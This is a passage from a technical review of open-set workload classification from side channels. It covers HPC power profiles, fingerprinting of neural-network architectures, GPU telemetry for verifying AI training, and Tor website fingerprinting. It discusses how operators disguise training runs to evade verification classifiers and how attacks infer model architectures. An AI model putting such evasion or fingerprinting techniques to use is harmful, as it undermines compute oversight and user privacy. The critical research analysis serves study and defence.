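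Chen, Chien and colleagues (2025) give an example of such false alarms in *Seeing is believing*. They trained Prodigy, an existing anomaly detector, on one healthy run of a language model's fine-tuning. Prodigy learns to reconstruct normal readings and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is too large. On repeats of the same healthy run, more than half of the errors exceeded the alarm threshold, evidently because one training run did not capture how much healthy runs vary.

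### Tests on supercomputers and GPU clusters

Supercomputer operators care about unknown workloads because people sometimes use the machines for unauthorised work. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) describes how to recognise common programs from the electric current a rack of computers draws. It proposes raising an alert when a workload matches none of these programs, and having someone examine the code.

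The most extensive test of rejection is in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024), which used a year of data from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The team recorded each job's average power per node at ten-second intervals. Each node runs only one job at a time, so the readings never mix two jobs (*Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, by the same team). The team summarised each job's power profile with 186 features, such as the number of power swings of a given size, and used a neural network to compress these to ten. The jobs had no labels for their power patterns, so the team used a clustering algorithm to group them by profile, which produced 119 classes.

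Their classifier rejects a job if it is too far from the centre of every known class. It learns by minimising

L = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(d_y − d_j)) + λd_y

where d_y is the distance to the correct centre, d_j the distance to another centre j, and λ a weight. The first term makes the correct centre the nearest one. By itself, that would allow a class to spread far into open space, so the second term pulls its members towards the centre.

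With 17 known classes and the rest unknown, accuracy was 93%. It fell to 87% with 111 known classes, which left less room between them. Karimi and colleagues also trained the classifier on the early months of the year and tested it on later ones, where open-set accuracy stayed between 82% and 91%. Identifying the known classes in later months was harder. An ordinary classifier trained on nine months of data correctly identified only 49% of jobs from known classes over the next three months.

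These results look much better than FLINT's, but the unknown jobs were probably unusually easy to reject. The researchers clustered about 200,000 jobs and kept only the roughly 60,000 that fell into large, uniform clusters. The "unknown" jobs came from these clusters too, whereas a real monitoring system would also have to deal with the other 140,000. The test is also somewhat circular, because the clustering and the classifier used the same ten features. The classes were therefore separate in that feature space by construction, which would not be true of classes defined by program or architecture.

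It is not entirely clear what the open-set accuracy measures. Karimi and colleagues describe it as accuracy on unknown jobs, but in their plots it rises and then falls as the distance threshold increases. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of unknown jobs rejected, so the plotted accuracy must also include known jobs. They do not separately report how many known jobs the classifier wrongly rejected, so a direct comparison with FLINT is impossible. The plots also show that accuracy depends heavily on the threshold, which an operator has to choose before seeing the unknown jobs.

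Karimi and colleagues sensibly propose clustering the rejected jobs every three or four months and having a person check any large new group. If the group makes sense as a class, they would add it and retrain the classifier.

Jang, Shim and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate Open-set Recognition for Memory Workload*, use a one-class detector for each known workload. Their data are the commands a computer sends to its memory chips, which are much more detailed than a power trace. They split the record into pieces of 100,000 commands, then count how often short command sequences occur and how often the workload uses each part of the memory. A classifier proposes a label, and the detector for that label compresses and reconstructs the counts. If the reconstruction is poor, the method labels the workload "unknown". Its accuracy in detecting unknown workloads was up to 37 percentage points higher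 than that of existing open-set methods. They attribute this to features designed for memory traces.

Leakage probably helped all the methods, because the known test pieces came from the same recordings as the training pieces and the unknown ones did not. A detector could therefore reject an unknown piece partly because its recording was unfamiliar.

Chen and colleagues' system, Unveil, uses anomaly detection on GPU clusters to find faults that slow down a machine-learning job without stopping it, rather than to identify the job. It takes about 400 readings from the host computer every tenth of a second and compares each three-second window with earlier windows from the same run. If at least two of its three detectors, one of which is an isolation forest, flag a window as unusual, Unveil compares the most abnormal kinds of reading with stored signatures of known faults. Flagged windows that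 match no signature go into a log for engineers, who can add new signatures later.

Separating the two decisions is useful because Unveil can flag a window as abnormal without naming a known fault. In runs with deliberately introduced faults, 40% of the flagged windows matched the expected signature. In healthy runs, no flagged window matched any fault. But every fault in these tests was already in the database, so it is unknown how often Unveil would give a new fault the name of a known one. It did confuse two known faults once, matching a window from a memory problem to the signature for a GPU power limit.

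Unveil also needs no separate healthy run, because it uses the job's own past as the reference. This works for a fault that develops or varies during a run, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a problem that is present from the start and remains completely stable. A verifier using the same reference might likewise miss an unknown workload that started before monitoring and ran steadily throughout.

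## How much accuracy is lost on an unknown architecture?

Many recent studies don't measure how much accuracy is lost on an unknown architecture. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses 60,000 recorded encrypted exchanges with ten language models. A random forest identified the model from packet sizes and timing with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, which is the average of the recall for each model. The study also covers reworded prompts and ten additional models, but the observer always had labelled traces of every candidate, so the results don't show how the attack performs on an unknown model.

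A few studies have compared known with unknown architectures. The loss depended mostly on what the label was.

### New members of a known family

In 2022, Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues ran image networks from eight families on a Jetson Nano, the small NVIDIA computer that Horváth and colleagues later probed (*DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*). NVIDIA's monitoring tool, which any user can run, reported memory use and CPU and GPU load about every 1.6 milliseconds. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the family from these readings, using 12 networks such as ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet152. They tested it on new runs of these 12, and then on eight other networks from five of the families, such as ResNet34 and ResNet101.

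Accuracy was 99% on the known networks and 87.2% on the new ones. They then repeated the experiment on two more powerful boards, with a new classifier for each:

| Board | Readings used | Known networks | New members of known families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | All | 99% | 87.2% |
| Jetson Xavier NX | All | 98.5% | 79.8% |
| Jetson Xavier NX | Memory and GPU | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Jetson TX2 | All | 98.9% | 95.6% |
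| Jetson TX2 | Memory only | 99.7% | 88.8% |
| Jetson TX2 | GPU only | 97.5% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on known networks is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. On the TX2, GPU load alone did almost as well as the full set of readings on known networks, but fell further behind on new ones. An attacker who chose the readings with the best closed-world score would have used memory alone, and scored seven points lower on new networks than with the full set.

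These percentages are less precise than they look because the 500 traces of new networks come from only eight networks, with 50 or 100 traces each. If the classifier consistently puts one network in the wrong family, accuracy falls by 10 or 20 points. The errors tended to cluster. On the Xavier NX, when the classifier used only memory readings, most of the loss came from DenseNets labelled as ResNets, because the two families' memory use has a similar shape on that board. On the TX2, with all readings, the classifier did badly only on ResNets. The difference between 79.8% and 95.6% may therefore be due to one or two networks.

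The new networks also closely resembled the training networks. Six of the eight are between two training networks in depth, as ResNet34 is between ResNet18 and ResNet50. A network much larger or smaller than any in the training set would probably have been harder to classify.

A classifier can also lose accuracy on a known architecture when the network processes different images. Patwari and colleagues adapted the networks to CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images in ten categories, and applied the original Jetson Nano classifier. Accuracy was 71.7% on the known architectures and 82.4% on the new members of their families. The known group did worse mainly because the classifier got every AlexNet trace wrong, and none of the new networks was related to AlexNet. For the known group, changing the images lowered accuracy more than changing the architecture had in the main experiment.

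Patwari and colleagues assume that the victim's network belongs to one of the eight families on the list, so every trace had a correct label available. If the network had come from any other family, none of the available labels would have been correct.

### Yes-or-no classifiers

Confidence thresholds are one way to handle an unknown architecture, but FLINT's threshold had almost no effect. Another way, used in DOC, is to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each target, so that even an unknown architecture has a correct answer, often "no".

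Shuvo and colleagues designed *FLARE* on this principle. One classifier separates convolutional networks from everything else, and another does the same for recurrent networks. The researchers recorded the Wi-Fi traffic of a Jetson Orin, a Windows laptop and a MacBook during federated learning. Each classifier contains two random forests. The first uses flow-level features, which summarise the rate and size of packets over the whole window. The second uses packet-level features, mainly a histogram of packet sizes. Either a logistic regression or a set of boosted decision trees then combines their outputs.

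With logistic regression, the results were as follows (mean ± standard deviation):

| Target | Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Closed-world | 0.985 ± 0.017 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.992 ± 0.008 |
| Convolutional | Open-world | 0.850 ± 0.122 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.914 ± 0.070 |
| Recurrent | Closed-world | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.962 ± 0.042 | 0.980 ± 0.022 |
| Recurrent | Open-world | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.800 ± 0.163 | 0.880 ± 0.098 |

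Boosted trees gave nearly the same open-world F1 scores, 0.909 ± 0.054 and 0.879 ± 0.074.

The score for convolutional networks fell because precision fell, which Shuvo and colleagues attribute to unseen models whose traffic resembled that of a convolutional network. The score for recurrent networks fell because recall fell. Unfamiliar networks of other kinds cannot lower recall, because it depends only on the windows that actually came from recurrent networks. Some of the recurrent networks in the open-world test were probably new variants that the classifier failed to recognise, but readers cannot check this because Shuvo and colleagues do not list the unseen architectures.

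The open-world test was probably tiny. The means and standard deviations in the table match five rounds of three target windows, with one error in each of three rounds. In that case, the entire loss for convolutional networks comes from three false alarms alongside 15 correct detections, and the loss for recurrent networks comes from three misses out of 15 target windows. A larger test would be unlikely to give the same figures.

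In *FLARE*'s closed-world test, combining both kinds of features worked best. In the open world, flow-level features alone did better with boosted trees, with an F1 of 0.929 ± 0.071 for convolutional networks and 0.917 ± 0.144 for recurrent ones. This does not establish that simple features generalise better, because in a test of this size the difference between 0.929 and 0.909 may be due to a single window.

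The packet-level features give somewhat stronger evidence. When they were used alone with boosted trees, their score for convolutional networks fell from 0.876 to 0.510, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. In the open world, the flow-level features alone raised no false alarms, which appeared only when the packet-level features were added. The histogram of packet sizes may describe particular networks too closely to help much with others.

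Fang, Miao and colleagues (2023) increased the number of unknown items step by step in *Gotcha! I Know What You are Doing on the FPGA Cloud*. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and cloud providers may one day let several customers share one. A spy circuit repeatedly wrote to the host computer's memory over a link that it shared with the victim's circuit. When the victim's circuit used the link, the spy circuit's bandwidth changed.

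Of the eight victim circuits, the closest to a neural network were a convolution and a matrix multiplication, which are building blocks of one. The others included an adder, a signal filter, an image watermarking program and a heat simulation. With 50 traces of each circuit, a random forest identified the correct circuit out of the eight 88% of the time.

For the open-world test, Fang and colleagues trained a yes-or-no classifier for each circuit. They left a random selection of the other circuits out of the training data but kept them in the test. Accuracy fell as the number of unseen circuits rose, to around 80% when half of the traces came from unseen circuits. The classifier for the signal filter did consistently well.

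The 88% and the 80% measure different things, although Fang and colleagues present the change as a modest decline. Guessing among eight circuits is right 12.5% of the time. In the yes-or-no test, if all eight circuits were equally common, as the design suggests, always answering "no" would be right 87.5% of the time. An accuracy of 80% would be worse than that. Recall and precision would show whether the classifiers were still useful, but Fang and colleagues report only accuracy for this test. Their curve is therefore evidence that unseen circuits harm performance, but not that the classifiers were still useful at the end of the curve.

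### Training and inference on new language models

The labels in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment do not refer to an architecture at all. With their coil around the supply cables of one H200, they recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Two of these were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training:

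- full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters;
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters;
- gradient accumulation, which processes several batches before each update.

This gave 680 traces. Another 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory and leaving the GPU idle.

In five-fold cross-validation with whole language models held out, accuracy was 97% and macro F1 was 0.955, averaged over four ways of dividing the data and two random seeds. The paper does not give a matching figure for known models, but it could not exceed 100%, so accuracy fell by at most three percentage points on new models.

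The likely reason is the optimizer update, during which the current briefly dips. The forward and backward passes depend on the architecture, but the update is much the same for every network, whether it is a Qwen model or a Llama model. The GPU reads each parameter and its gradient, does a little arithmetic and writes back the new value.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update, the two passes and inference differ most clearly below 200 Hz. Almost all of the signal's power lies below 20 kHz, so fast sampling adds little. Accuracy was still about 95% when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold.

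A classifier can apply the label "training" to a new model because the model goes through a familiar operation. Architecture names have no such common element. ResNet50 is recognisable because its sequence of layers differs from those of other networks, and learning that sequence teaches a classifier nothing about what a new architecture is called. The classifier may detect that the new trace looks different, but it cannot name the architecture.

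The label is narrower than it seems. As Kimpson and colleagues point out, a program can run the optimizer update and discard the result. A detection therefore means that the GPU is following the schedule of a training run, but not necessarily that a model is learning anything.

The device, the three classes and the three training recipes were also the same in training and test. Every sequence was 512 tokens long, and "inference" always meant passing a whole sequence through the model without generating text. The models in the two sets were often related too. The corpus contains Qwen3 in three sizes, so when Qwen3-14B was in the test set, at least one of the two smaller ones was nearly always in the training set.

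It is unclear whether the non-AI workloads were also new to the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp grouped the traces by model, but do not explain how they divided the traces from the 25 workloads that have no model. If they split those traces at random, a sorting trace in the test set would typically have had about eight other sorting traces in the training set. This would make the classifier look better at recognising non-AI work than it is.

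It would matter much less for the language models. The classifier made about 32 errors on 930 traces. Even if all of them were on language models, accuracy on the 680 language-model traces would still be about 95%. Rahman and Tajdari also left out non-AI workloads, one at a time, and their classifier averaged 97.6% on these when it only had to separate training from everything else.

Kimpson has since checked the result on the same traces. Using 25 features of his own and a sampling rate of 200 kHz, he obtained 91% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.891, again with whole models held out. Gargiulo and Kulp's features still gave a macro F1 of 0.930 at a slightly lower rate, so the slower sampling explains only part of the gap. Kimpson also recorded 300 new traces to the same design and obtained a macro F1 of 0.933 on them. The finding seems solid, although someone who has to rebuild the classifier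 may get slightly less than 97%.

A harder test used a transformer with 168 million parameters, about 1/24 the size of the smallest model in the corpus. A classifier fitted to the 930 ordinary traces flagged all of the transformer's ordinary training. It flagged only 2.4% of its prefill, the stage in which a language model reads the prompt, and none of its text generation, which was absent from the corpus. This suggests that the "training" label generalizes well beyond the models in the training data.

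But a second version, which was also fitted to disguised training, classified 100% of the prefill as training. Prefill is the one form of inference that Gargiulo and Kulp had recorded, so this classifier failed on a kind of work for which it had a correct label. The new model may not be the only cause, because Kimpson's equipment lacked a filter that Gargiulo and Kulp's had. Both versions would have passed a check that covered only training and text generation, so a verifier would have had no obvious reason to prefer one to the other.

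### Which labels carry over

The effect of a missing label can be separated from the effect of a harder test item. Suppose a share *n* of all traces comes from new architectures, and a fraction *c* of these has a correct label on the list. If the classifier never rejects a trace, its overall accuracy is

*a*(1 − *n*) + *bcn*

where *a* is its accuracy on known architectures and *b* its accuracy on new ones that have a correct label. For Patwari and colleagues' classifier on the Jetson Nano, *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.872. If a quarter of the traces come from new networks and all of these belong to known families, overall accuracy is about 96%. If none of them does, it is about 74%. The missing label costs 25 points and the harder test items only three.

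Coarser labels raise *c*, because they cover more of the new architectures, but they also reveal less about the model.

A coarser label does not always raise *b*. *FLARE*'s two families are much broader than the eight in Patwari and colleagues' study, but its recall on recurrent networks still fell to 0.80. A small convolutional network can send smaller updates than a large recurrent one, so a pattern that separates the two families in one collection of networks may not hold in another. *FLARE* also trained the convolutional networks on images and the recurrent ones on sequence data, so its classifiers may partly have learned to recognise the data.

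A label is most likely to carry over to an unknown architecture if it corresponds to something that every workload in the class does and other workloads do not. "Training" comes fairly close, because ordinary training always includes a backward pass and a weight update. This helps a verifier, who needs to know whether training is happening and often does not need the model's name. An attacker who wants to copy a design does need the name, and a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot name a new design.

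## What happens when the unfamiliar thing is the kind of work or the hardware?

Gargiulo and Kulp had their classifier label new language models, but always on the same GPU and with the same few kinds of work. Most of the evidence on unfamiliar hardware and work comes from Rahman and Tajdari, who in June 2026 reported on 1,404 runs across nine models of NVIDIA GPU. These ranged from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-centre GPU with 192 GB. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle GPUs. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

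The method reads nine counters each second, covering how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. NVIDIA GPUs already keep these counters, so reading them does not slow the work. A random forest uses 166 features from each 30-second window to classify whether the GPU is training a model.

Because the classifier only decides whether a workload is training, every unfamiliar workload has a correct label. But the "not training" class includes everything else a GPU can do, and only about 60 workloads represent that class.

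### What each accuracy measures

Rahman and Tajdari give several accuracies, which differ in what they left out of the training data:

| Left out of the training data | Disguised runs in the test? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen runs | Yes | 98.2% |
| Randomly chosen runs | No | 100% |
| One ordinary workload at a time | No | 97.6% on average |
| One GPU model at a time | Apparently not | 99.8% to 100% |
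| One family of disguises at a time, 18 families | Only disguised runs | 95.2% on average |
| The same, plus two families designed with access to the classifier | Only disguised runs | 92.2% on average |

The headline figure of 98.2% comes from five-fold cross-validation that kept all windows of a run in the same fold. This prevents leakage between overlapping windows, but the training data could still include other runs of the same workload. The figure therefore applies to new recordings of known workloads. Rahman and Tajdari present it as a result for undisguised work, which cannot be right, because the test covered 1,396 runs and only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised.

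The 100% result on undisguised runs is hard to reconcile with the headline classifier's false-positive rate of 3.1%, because false positives can only come from work that is not training, and none of that work was disguised. The 100% probably comes from a classifier fitted only to undisguised runs. If so, adding disguised training to the data made the classifier more likely to mistake other work for training.

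The 97.6% average is the most relevant figure for unfamiliar work. Rahman and Tajdari held out each of about 90 ordinary workloads in turn, including training and inference, and tested the classifier on it. If each workload counts equally, a classifier that got two completely wrong and all the others right would score about the same. The paper does not give results for individual ordinary workloads, so readers cannot tell whether the errors were concentrated in this way or spread out.

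Most of the workloads also closely resembled others in the training data. For example, leaving out inference with one language model still leaves inference with many others in that data. Leaving out all cryptocurrency mining, or all video processing, would be more informative.

Some of the paper's counts disagree. The text lists 19 workloads that are neither training nor inference, a table lists 16, and the stated total of 162 is higher than the sum with either number. Confusion about the splits matters more, and it has already led to an error in other work. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% as Rahman and Tajdari's average on unseen disguises, but the correct figure is 92.2%.

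### Moving to another GPU

Rahman and Tajdari also trained a classifier on each GPU model alone and tested it on the others. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the training and test GPUs were both data-centre models. Classifiers trained on a laptop or desktop GPU often fell below 50% on data-centre GPUs, which is worse than always giving the more common answer.

Training on eight GPU models and testing on the ninth almost eliminated the loss in accuracy. Accuracy was 100% on eight of the nine. On the B200, it was 99.8% in the paper's table and 99.4% in its text, a difference too small to matter.

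An example with invented numbers shows why variety helps. Suppose a laptop GPU draws 50 watts during inference and 80 watts during training. A forest fitted to that GPU alone can put a threshold at 65 watts and be right nearly every time. But a data-centre GPU may draw 300 watts during inference, and the forest would label all of that inference "training". Once the training data include both GPUs, a threshold on power no longer separates the two classes, so the trees have to use something that differs between training and inference on both GPUs, such as a regular rhythm. In the two-stage version they intend for deployment, Rahman and Tajdari also exclude absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from the stage that separates training from inference.

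On the RTX 4050, the laptop chip, a classifier trained on other runs from the same chip reached 95.1%, while one trained only on the other eight GPU models reached 100%. Training on a variety of GPUs may even matter more than training on the target GPU, but the eight models also supplied many more runs, so the difference could come from the amount of data.

The GPUs left out were fairly similar to the others. All nine were NVIDIA products released since 2020, and the two A100 models differ mainly in memory size. For every GPU except the RTX 4050, the training data still contained another of the same hardware generation. Leaving out a GPU also did not mean leaving out the workloads that ran on it, so no test combined an unfamiliar GPU with unfamiliar work. Rahman and Tajdari consider transfer from a single GPU irrelevant to governance, because a regulator can collect data from many. That seems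 reasonable for chips on general sale, but less so for an operator's own chip design.

Other side channels have shown similar losses. Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *InferNet*, extended the *EZClone* study, in which a change of GPU had cut accuracy on exact architectures from 100% to below 50%. The losses were much the same in their larger test, even though both GPUs belong to one hardware generation, but the best classifier still named the family correctly in over 96% of cases. (Some of the paper's top-five accuracies are lower than the corresponding top-one accuracies, which is impossible, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

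Changing the software had a similar effect. TensorFlow, another neural network framework, runs largely different programs on the GPU than PyTorch does for the same architecture. No classifier trained on one framework exceeded 65% on the other. When Anwar and colleagues trained on both, a random forest reached 100%. Training on both is a useful fix for these two popular frameworks, but it doesn't test how a classifier handles an unfamiliar one.

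Even chips of the same type can differ enough that an attack trained on some works poorly on others. Golder, Das and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack*, measured the power draw of 30 microcontrollers of the same type while they encrypted data. They trained a neural network to read one byte of the secret key, which has 256 possible values, from these power traces. When the network was trained on traces from four chips, its accuracy on some of the others was only about 8%. Adding a preprocessing step that keeps the main directions in which the traces vary raised accuracy to at least 89% on every chip, and 99.4% on average. *s-MDM* (2026) attributes such drops in accuracy to manufacturing differences, the wiring of the circuit board and changes in noise.

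However, *REVELIO* (2025), a study of software that estimates how hard a person is concentrating, found that training on varied tasks protected against choosing one very poor source of data but did not ensure good results on a new task. The result comes from a distant field, but it is a reason not to assume that an attack trained on nine GPU models will work on a tenth.

It is unknown whether classifiers that use an external coil transfer between GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a single H200, and their classifier uses only the current, without the other counters that may have helped Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

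### When reading a prompt looks like training

The more surprising failure involves running a language model, one of the most common jobs in a data centre. The model first reads the user's prompt (the prefill stage) and then generates its reply one token, or word fragment, at a time. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that prefill processes the whole prompt in parallel and keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while generation spends most of its time loading data from memory. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, *AIMeter* (2025) recorded a peak power draw almost 90 watts higher during prefill than during generation.

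Prefill therefore resembles training more than generation does. It is essentially a training step without the backward pass and the update. In Rahman and Tajdari's sweep of 286 non-training configurations, prefill with 32-bit numbers had almost exactly the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training. They do not report how their classifier labels these configurations.

When Kimpson tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two forests on his small transformer in November 2026, he also included three hidden training runs. The table gives the share of windows that each forest labelled "training":

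| Work on the GPU | Forest fitted to ordinary traces | Forest also fitted to disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Token generation | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Two hidden training runs | 100% | 100% |
| A third hidden training run | 0% | 100% |

A verifier using the first forest would miss one hidden run completely. Using the second, it would catch all three hidden runs but also accuse every operator whose GPUs process prompts in this way.

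Neither forest showed any sign of this. Both classified ordinary training and token generation correctly, and the traces used to build them already included work much like prefill. Gargiulo and Kulp compared the forests by how much training each one detected, and adding disguised examples improved that result.

Even Kimpson's check on whether the forests carried over to his recordings missed the problem. It required a forest to flag at least 80% of ordinary training and at most 20% of ordinary inference. The second forest passed, flagging only 16.7% of inference, because the test contained 850 windows of generation and only 170 of prefill. With equal numbers of each, it would have flagged 50% of inference and failed.

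The added examples probably moved the boundary between training and inference. Training disguised as inference lies close to real inference in the feature space, so a forest fitted to it labels more of the space near real inference as "training". The inference examples from Gargiulo and Kulp's 17 models would limit this shift near those models, but not necessarily near a much smaller model.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Kimpson also fitted a third forest to the 300 traces he had recorded following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, none of which contained disguised training. At a threshold set on generation and idle time, this forest flagged 100% of prefill but only 0.6% of the hidden training run that the first forest had missed. Every prefill window had a higher training score than nearly every window of the hidden run, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging prefill would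 have missed almost all of the hidden training. Kimpson recorded these traces with the same GPU and probe as the test, so the failure does not depend on a change of equipment.

When Kimpson included the small transformer's own prefill in the training data, a classifier flagged only 4% of it. This result is encouraging, but he measured it on the same windows he used to fit the classifier. The approach also requires the verifier to know in advance which ordinary work to include. Rahman and Tajdari name several kinds of ordinary work that their data lack, including inference for many users at once and routine data processing.

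Prompt reading, or prefill, may also cause false alarms when a detector monitors a whole facility. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested on simulated data-centre power looks for the steady rhythm of a large training run. Their simulation models prefill as tenth-of-a-second pulses that arrive at random, but they acknowledge that a group of servers dedicated to prefill, or a large batch of inference jobs, may have a steady rhythm of its own and set off the detector. Their 1% false-alarm rate does not cover such cases.

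Unfamiliar training can produce the opposite error. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) fitted a one-class model to GPU power readings from Llama training runs. Qwen training runs looked similar to Llama's, and BERT, an older language model, fell near the boundary. Training the image network ResNet50 produced readings much further away, as did inference. A verifier who treated anything unlike Llama training as "not training" would therefore miss the ResNet50 runs.

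### Disguises that are not on the list

Rahman and Tajdari played both the operator and the verifier for five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises, tried them on the existing classifier, and then added them to its training data. The table shows how much of the disguised training the classifier detected:

| Round | Classifier from before the round | Retrained without the disguise being tested | Retrained with it |
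|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% | 100% |
| 5, with access to the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

Gargiulo and Kulp found a similar pattern with four disguises. A forest trained on three of them detected the fourth at least 99% of the time for three of the four disguises. For the remaining disguise, the 95% interval for the detection rate was 48% to 88%. The interval rose to 86% to 100% when the training data included examples of that disguise from other language models.

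Both papers report averages or ranges, but an operator can choose the disguise that works best. Against an operator who does, Rahman and Tajdari's 43% is more relevant than their average of 92%. The multi-GPU results are more encouraging for a verifier, because large training runs need many GPUs.

Leaving out one disguise at a time probably overstates how well a classifier would do against a truly new one. Some of Rahman and Tajdari's families are multi-GPU versions of others. They also designed some features in response to particular disguises, so the classifier could still contain information about a disguise whose runs were left out of training. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% with an extra rule, but they built the rule for that disguise, so the disguise can hardly count as unseen. The first column of the table is closer to a verifier's real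 situation, because the disguise in that column was developed after the classifier.

A list of known disguises is also a closed world. The researchers left one disguise out of a list they had written themselves, whereas an operator can invent one that isn't on the list and has no reason to publish it. The 100% in the last column applies only to disguises the verifier has already found. Adding examples is still worthwhile because it usually improved detection of the other disguises, but Kimpson's prefill result is a reason to recheck ordinary work after each addition.

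Rahman and Tajdari think the defender has a structural advantage, because training needs a backward pass, which takes extra energy however the operator disguises it. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69% in the models for which they give figures. But this slowdown does not ensure that a classifier will give the right label, because the verifier does not know how much useful work the GPU is doing for the energy it uses.

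Long training runs give the verifier more chances to detect them. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a day the detector caught 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. The detector needed no examples of disguised training. But in 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so even watching for much longer would probably not have caught them.

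## What did website fingerprinting research learn when it left the closed world?

Website fingerprinting researchers have argued about closed-world tests since at least 2014, and since 2022 they have also tested classifiers on the traffic of real users. Accuracy on a fixed list of websites poorly predicted the later results, partly because the lists were short and the researchers had generated the traffic themselves.

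Most of this work concerns Tor, a network that hides which websites its users visit. Tor sends each connection through three volunteer-run computers called relays. The operator of the first relay, the guard, can see the user's IP address but not the destination, while the operator of the last, the exit relay, can see only the destination. An observer at the guard, or anywhere between the guard and the user, sees only encrypted data, but a page full of images produces a different traffic pattern from a page of text. To exploit this, the observer visits the sites of interest many times, trains a classifier on the recorded traffic, and applies it to the user's connection.

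### Fixed lists and early objections

Tor was hard to fingerprint at first because it packs data into cells of about 512 bytes, which hides the packet sizes that earlier attacks relied on. *Deep Fingerprinting* recounts the early results. In 2009, Herrmann and colleagues reached only 3% accuracy in a closed world of 775 sites. Two years later, Panchenko and colleagues reached 55% on the same data with better features. In 2014, Wang and colleagues reported 91%, but on only 100 sites, so better classifiers explain only part of the improvement.

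Juárez and colleagues objected in the same year that such tests made the task too easy. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) reports that Juárez and colleagues showed accuracy fell considerably under more realistic conditions, such as more sites, different browser versions, users who open inner pages or several tabs, observers at a different network location, and websites that change after the training data are collected. Even a good classifier becomes outdated within about two weeks.

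Some of the assumptions that Juárez and colleagues criticised remain standard. *RegulaTor* (Holland and Hopper, 2020) lists three from their paper: the observer can tell when a page starts and finishes loading, can filter out all other traffic, and can reproduce the user's browser, device and location when collecting training data. All three favour the observer, which is acceptable in a study of defences but not in an estimate of how well an attack would work.

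In 2016, Panchenko and colleagues tested how far the attack could scale. Their classifier used the running total of packet sizes, counting incoming packets as negative. It reached 91% accuracy in a closed world and flagged 96% of monitored visits in an open one. The false-positive rate was 9.61% when every monitored site had its own class and 1.9% when they all shared one. They concluded that the number of pages on the web made the attack much harder than researchers had thought. Recognising whole sites was more realistic than recognising single pages, and easier for existing classifiers.

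### What the unmonitored set does

In an open-world test, the unmonitored set represents the rest of the web. *Deep Fingerprinting* includes such a test. It used an automated browser to visit the home pages of 95 popular sites 1,000 times each. Each visit became a sequence of directions, +1 for a cell sent and −1 for a cell received, and the paper trained a neural network on up to 5,000 of these values per visit. The network's closed-world accuracy was 98.3%.

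The open-world experiment used about 40,000 other sites, each visited once. Up to 20,000 of these went into the training data as one extra class, and a different 20,000 went into the test, so every unmonitored site in the test was new to the network. The network flagged 95.7% of the monitored visits and 0.7% of the unmonitored ones as monitored. The task was easier in one respect, because a flag counted as correct even if the network named the wrong monitored site.

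The false-positive rate fell as the researchers increased the number of unmonitored sites in training from 900 to 20,000, while recall dropped slightly. Shadbeh and colleagues later found the same effect with real Tor traffic. With recall held at 90%, increasing the unmonitored traces from 2,000 to 20,000 cut the false-positive rate from about 0.8% to 0.2%. This is likely because only a few unmonitored sites resemble any given monitored one, and a small sample may contain none of them.

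The size of the unmonitored set in the test, by contrast, can raise accuracy without improving the classifier. Shusterman, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Prime+Probe 1, JavaScript 0*, studied an attack that requires no access to network traffic. A malicious page in one browser tab repeatedly searches a string long enough to fill the processor's cache. The search slows down when a site in another tab uses the cache, and the pattern of delays identifies that site.

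With 100 possible sites, accuracy was 74.5%. Adding 5,000 visits to other sites, each visited once, raised accuracy to 80.2% but lowered F1 from 70% to 67%. For a variant that needs no JavaScript, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 60.9% and F1 fell from 48% to 45%.

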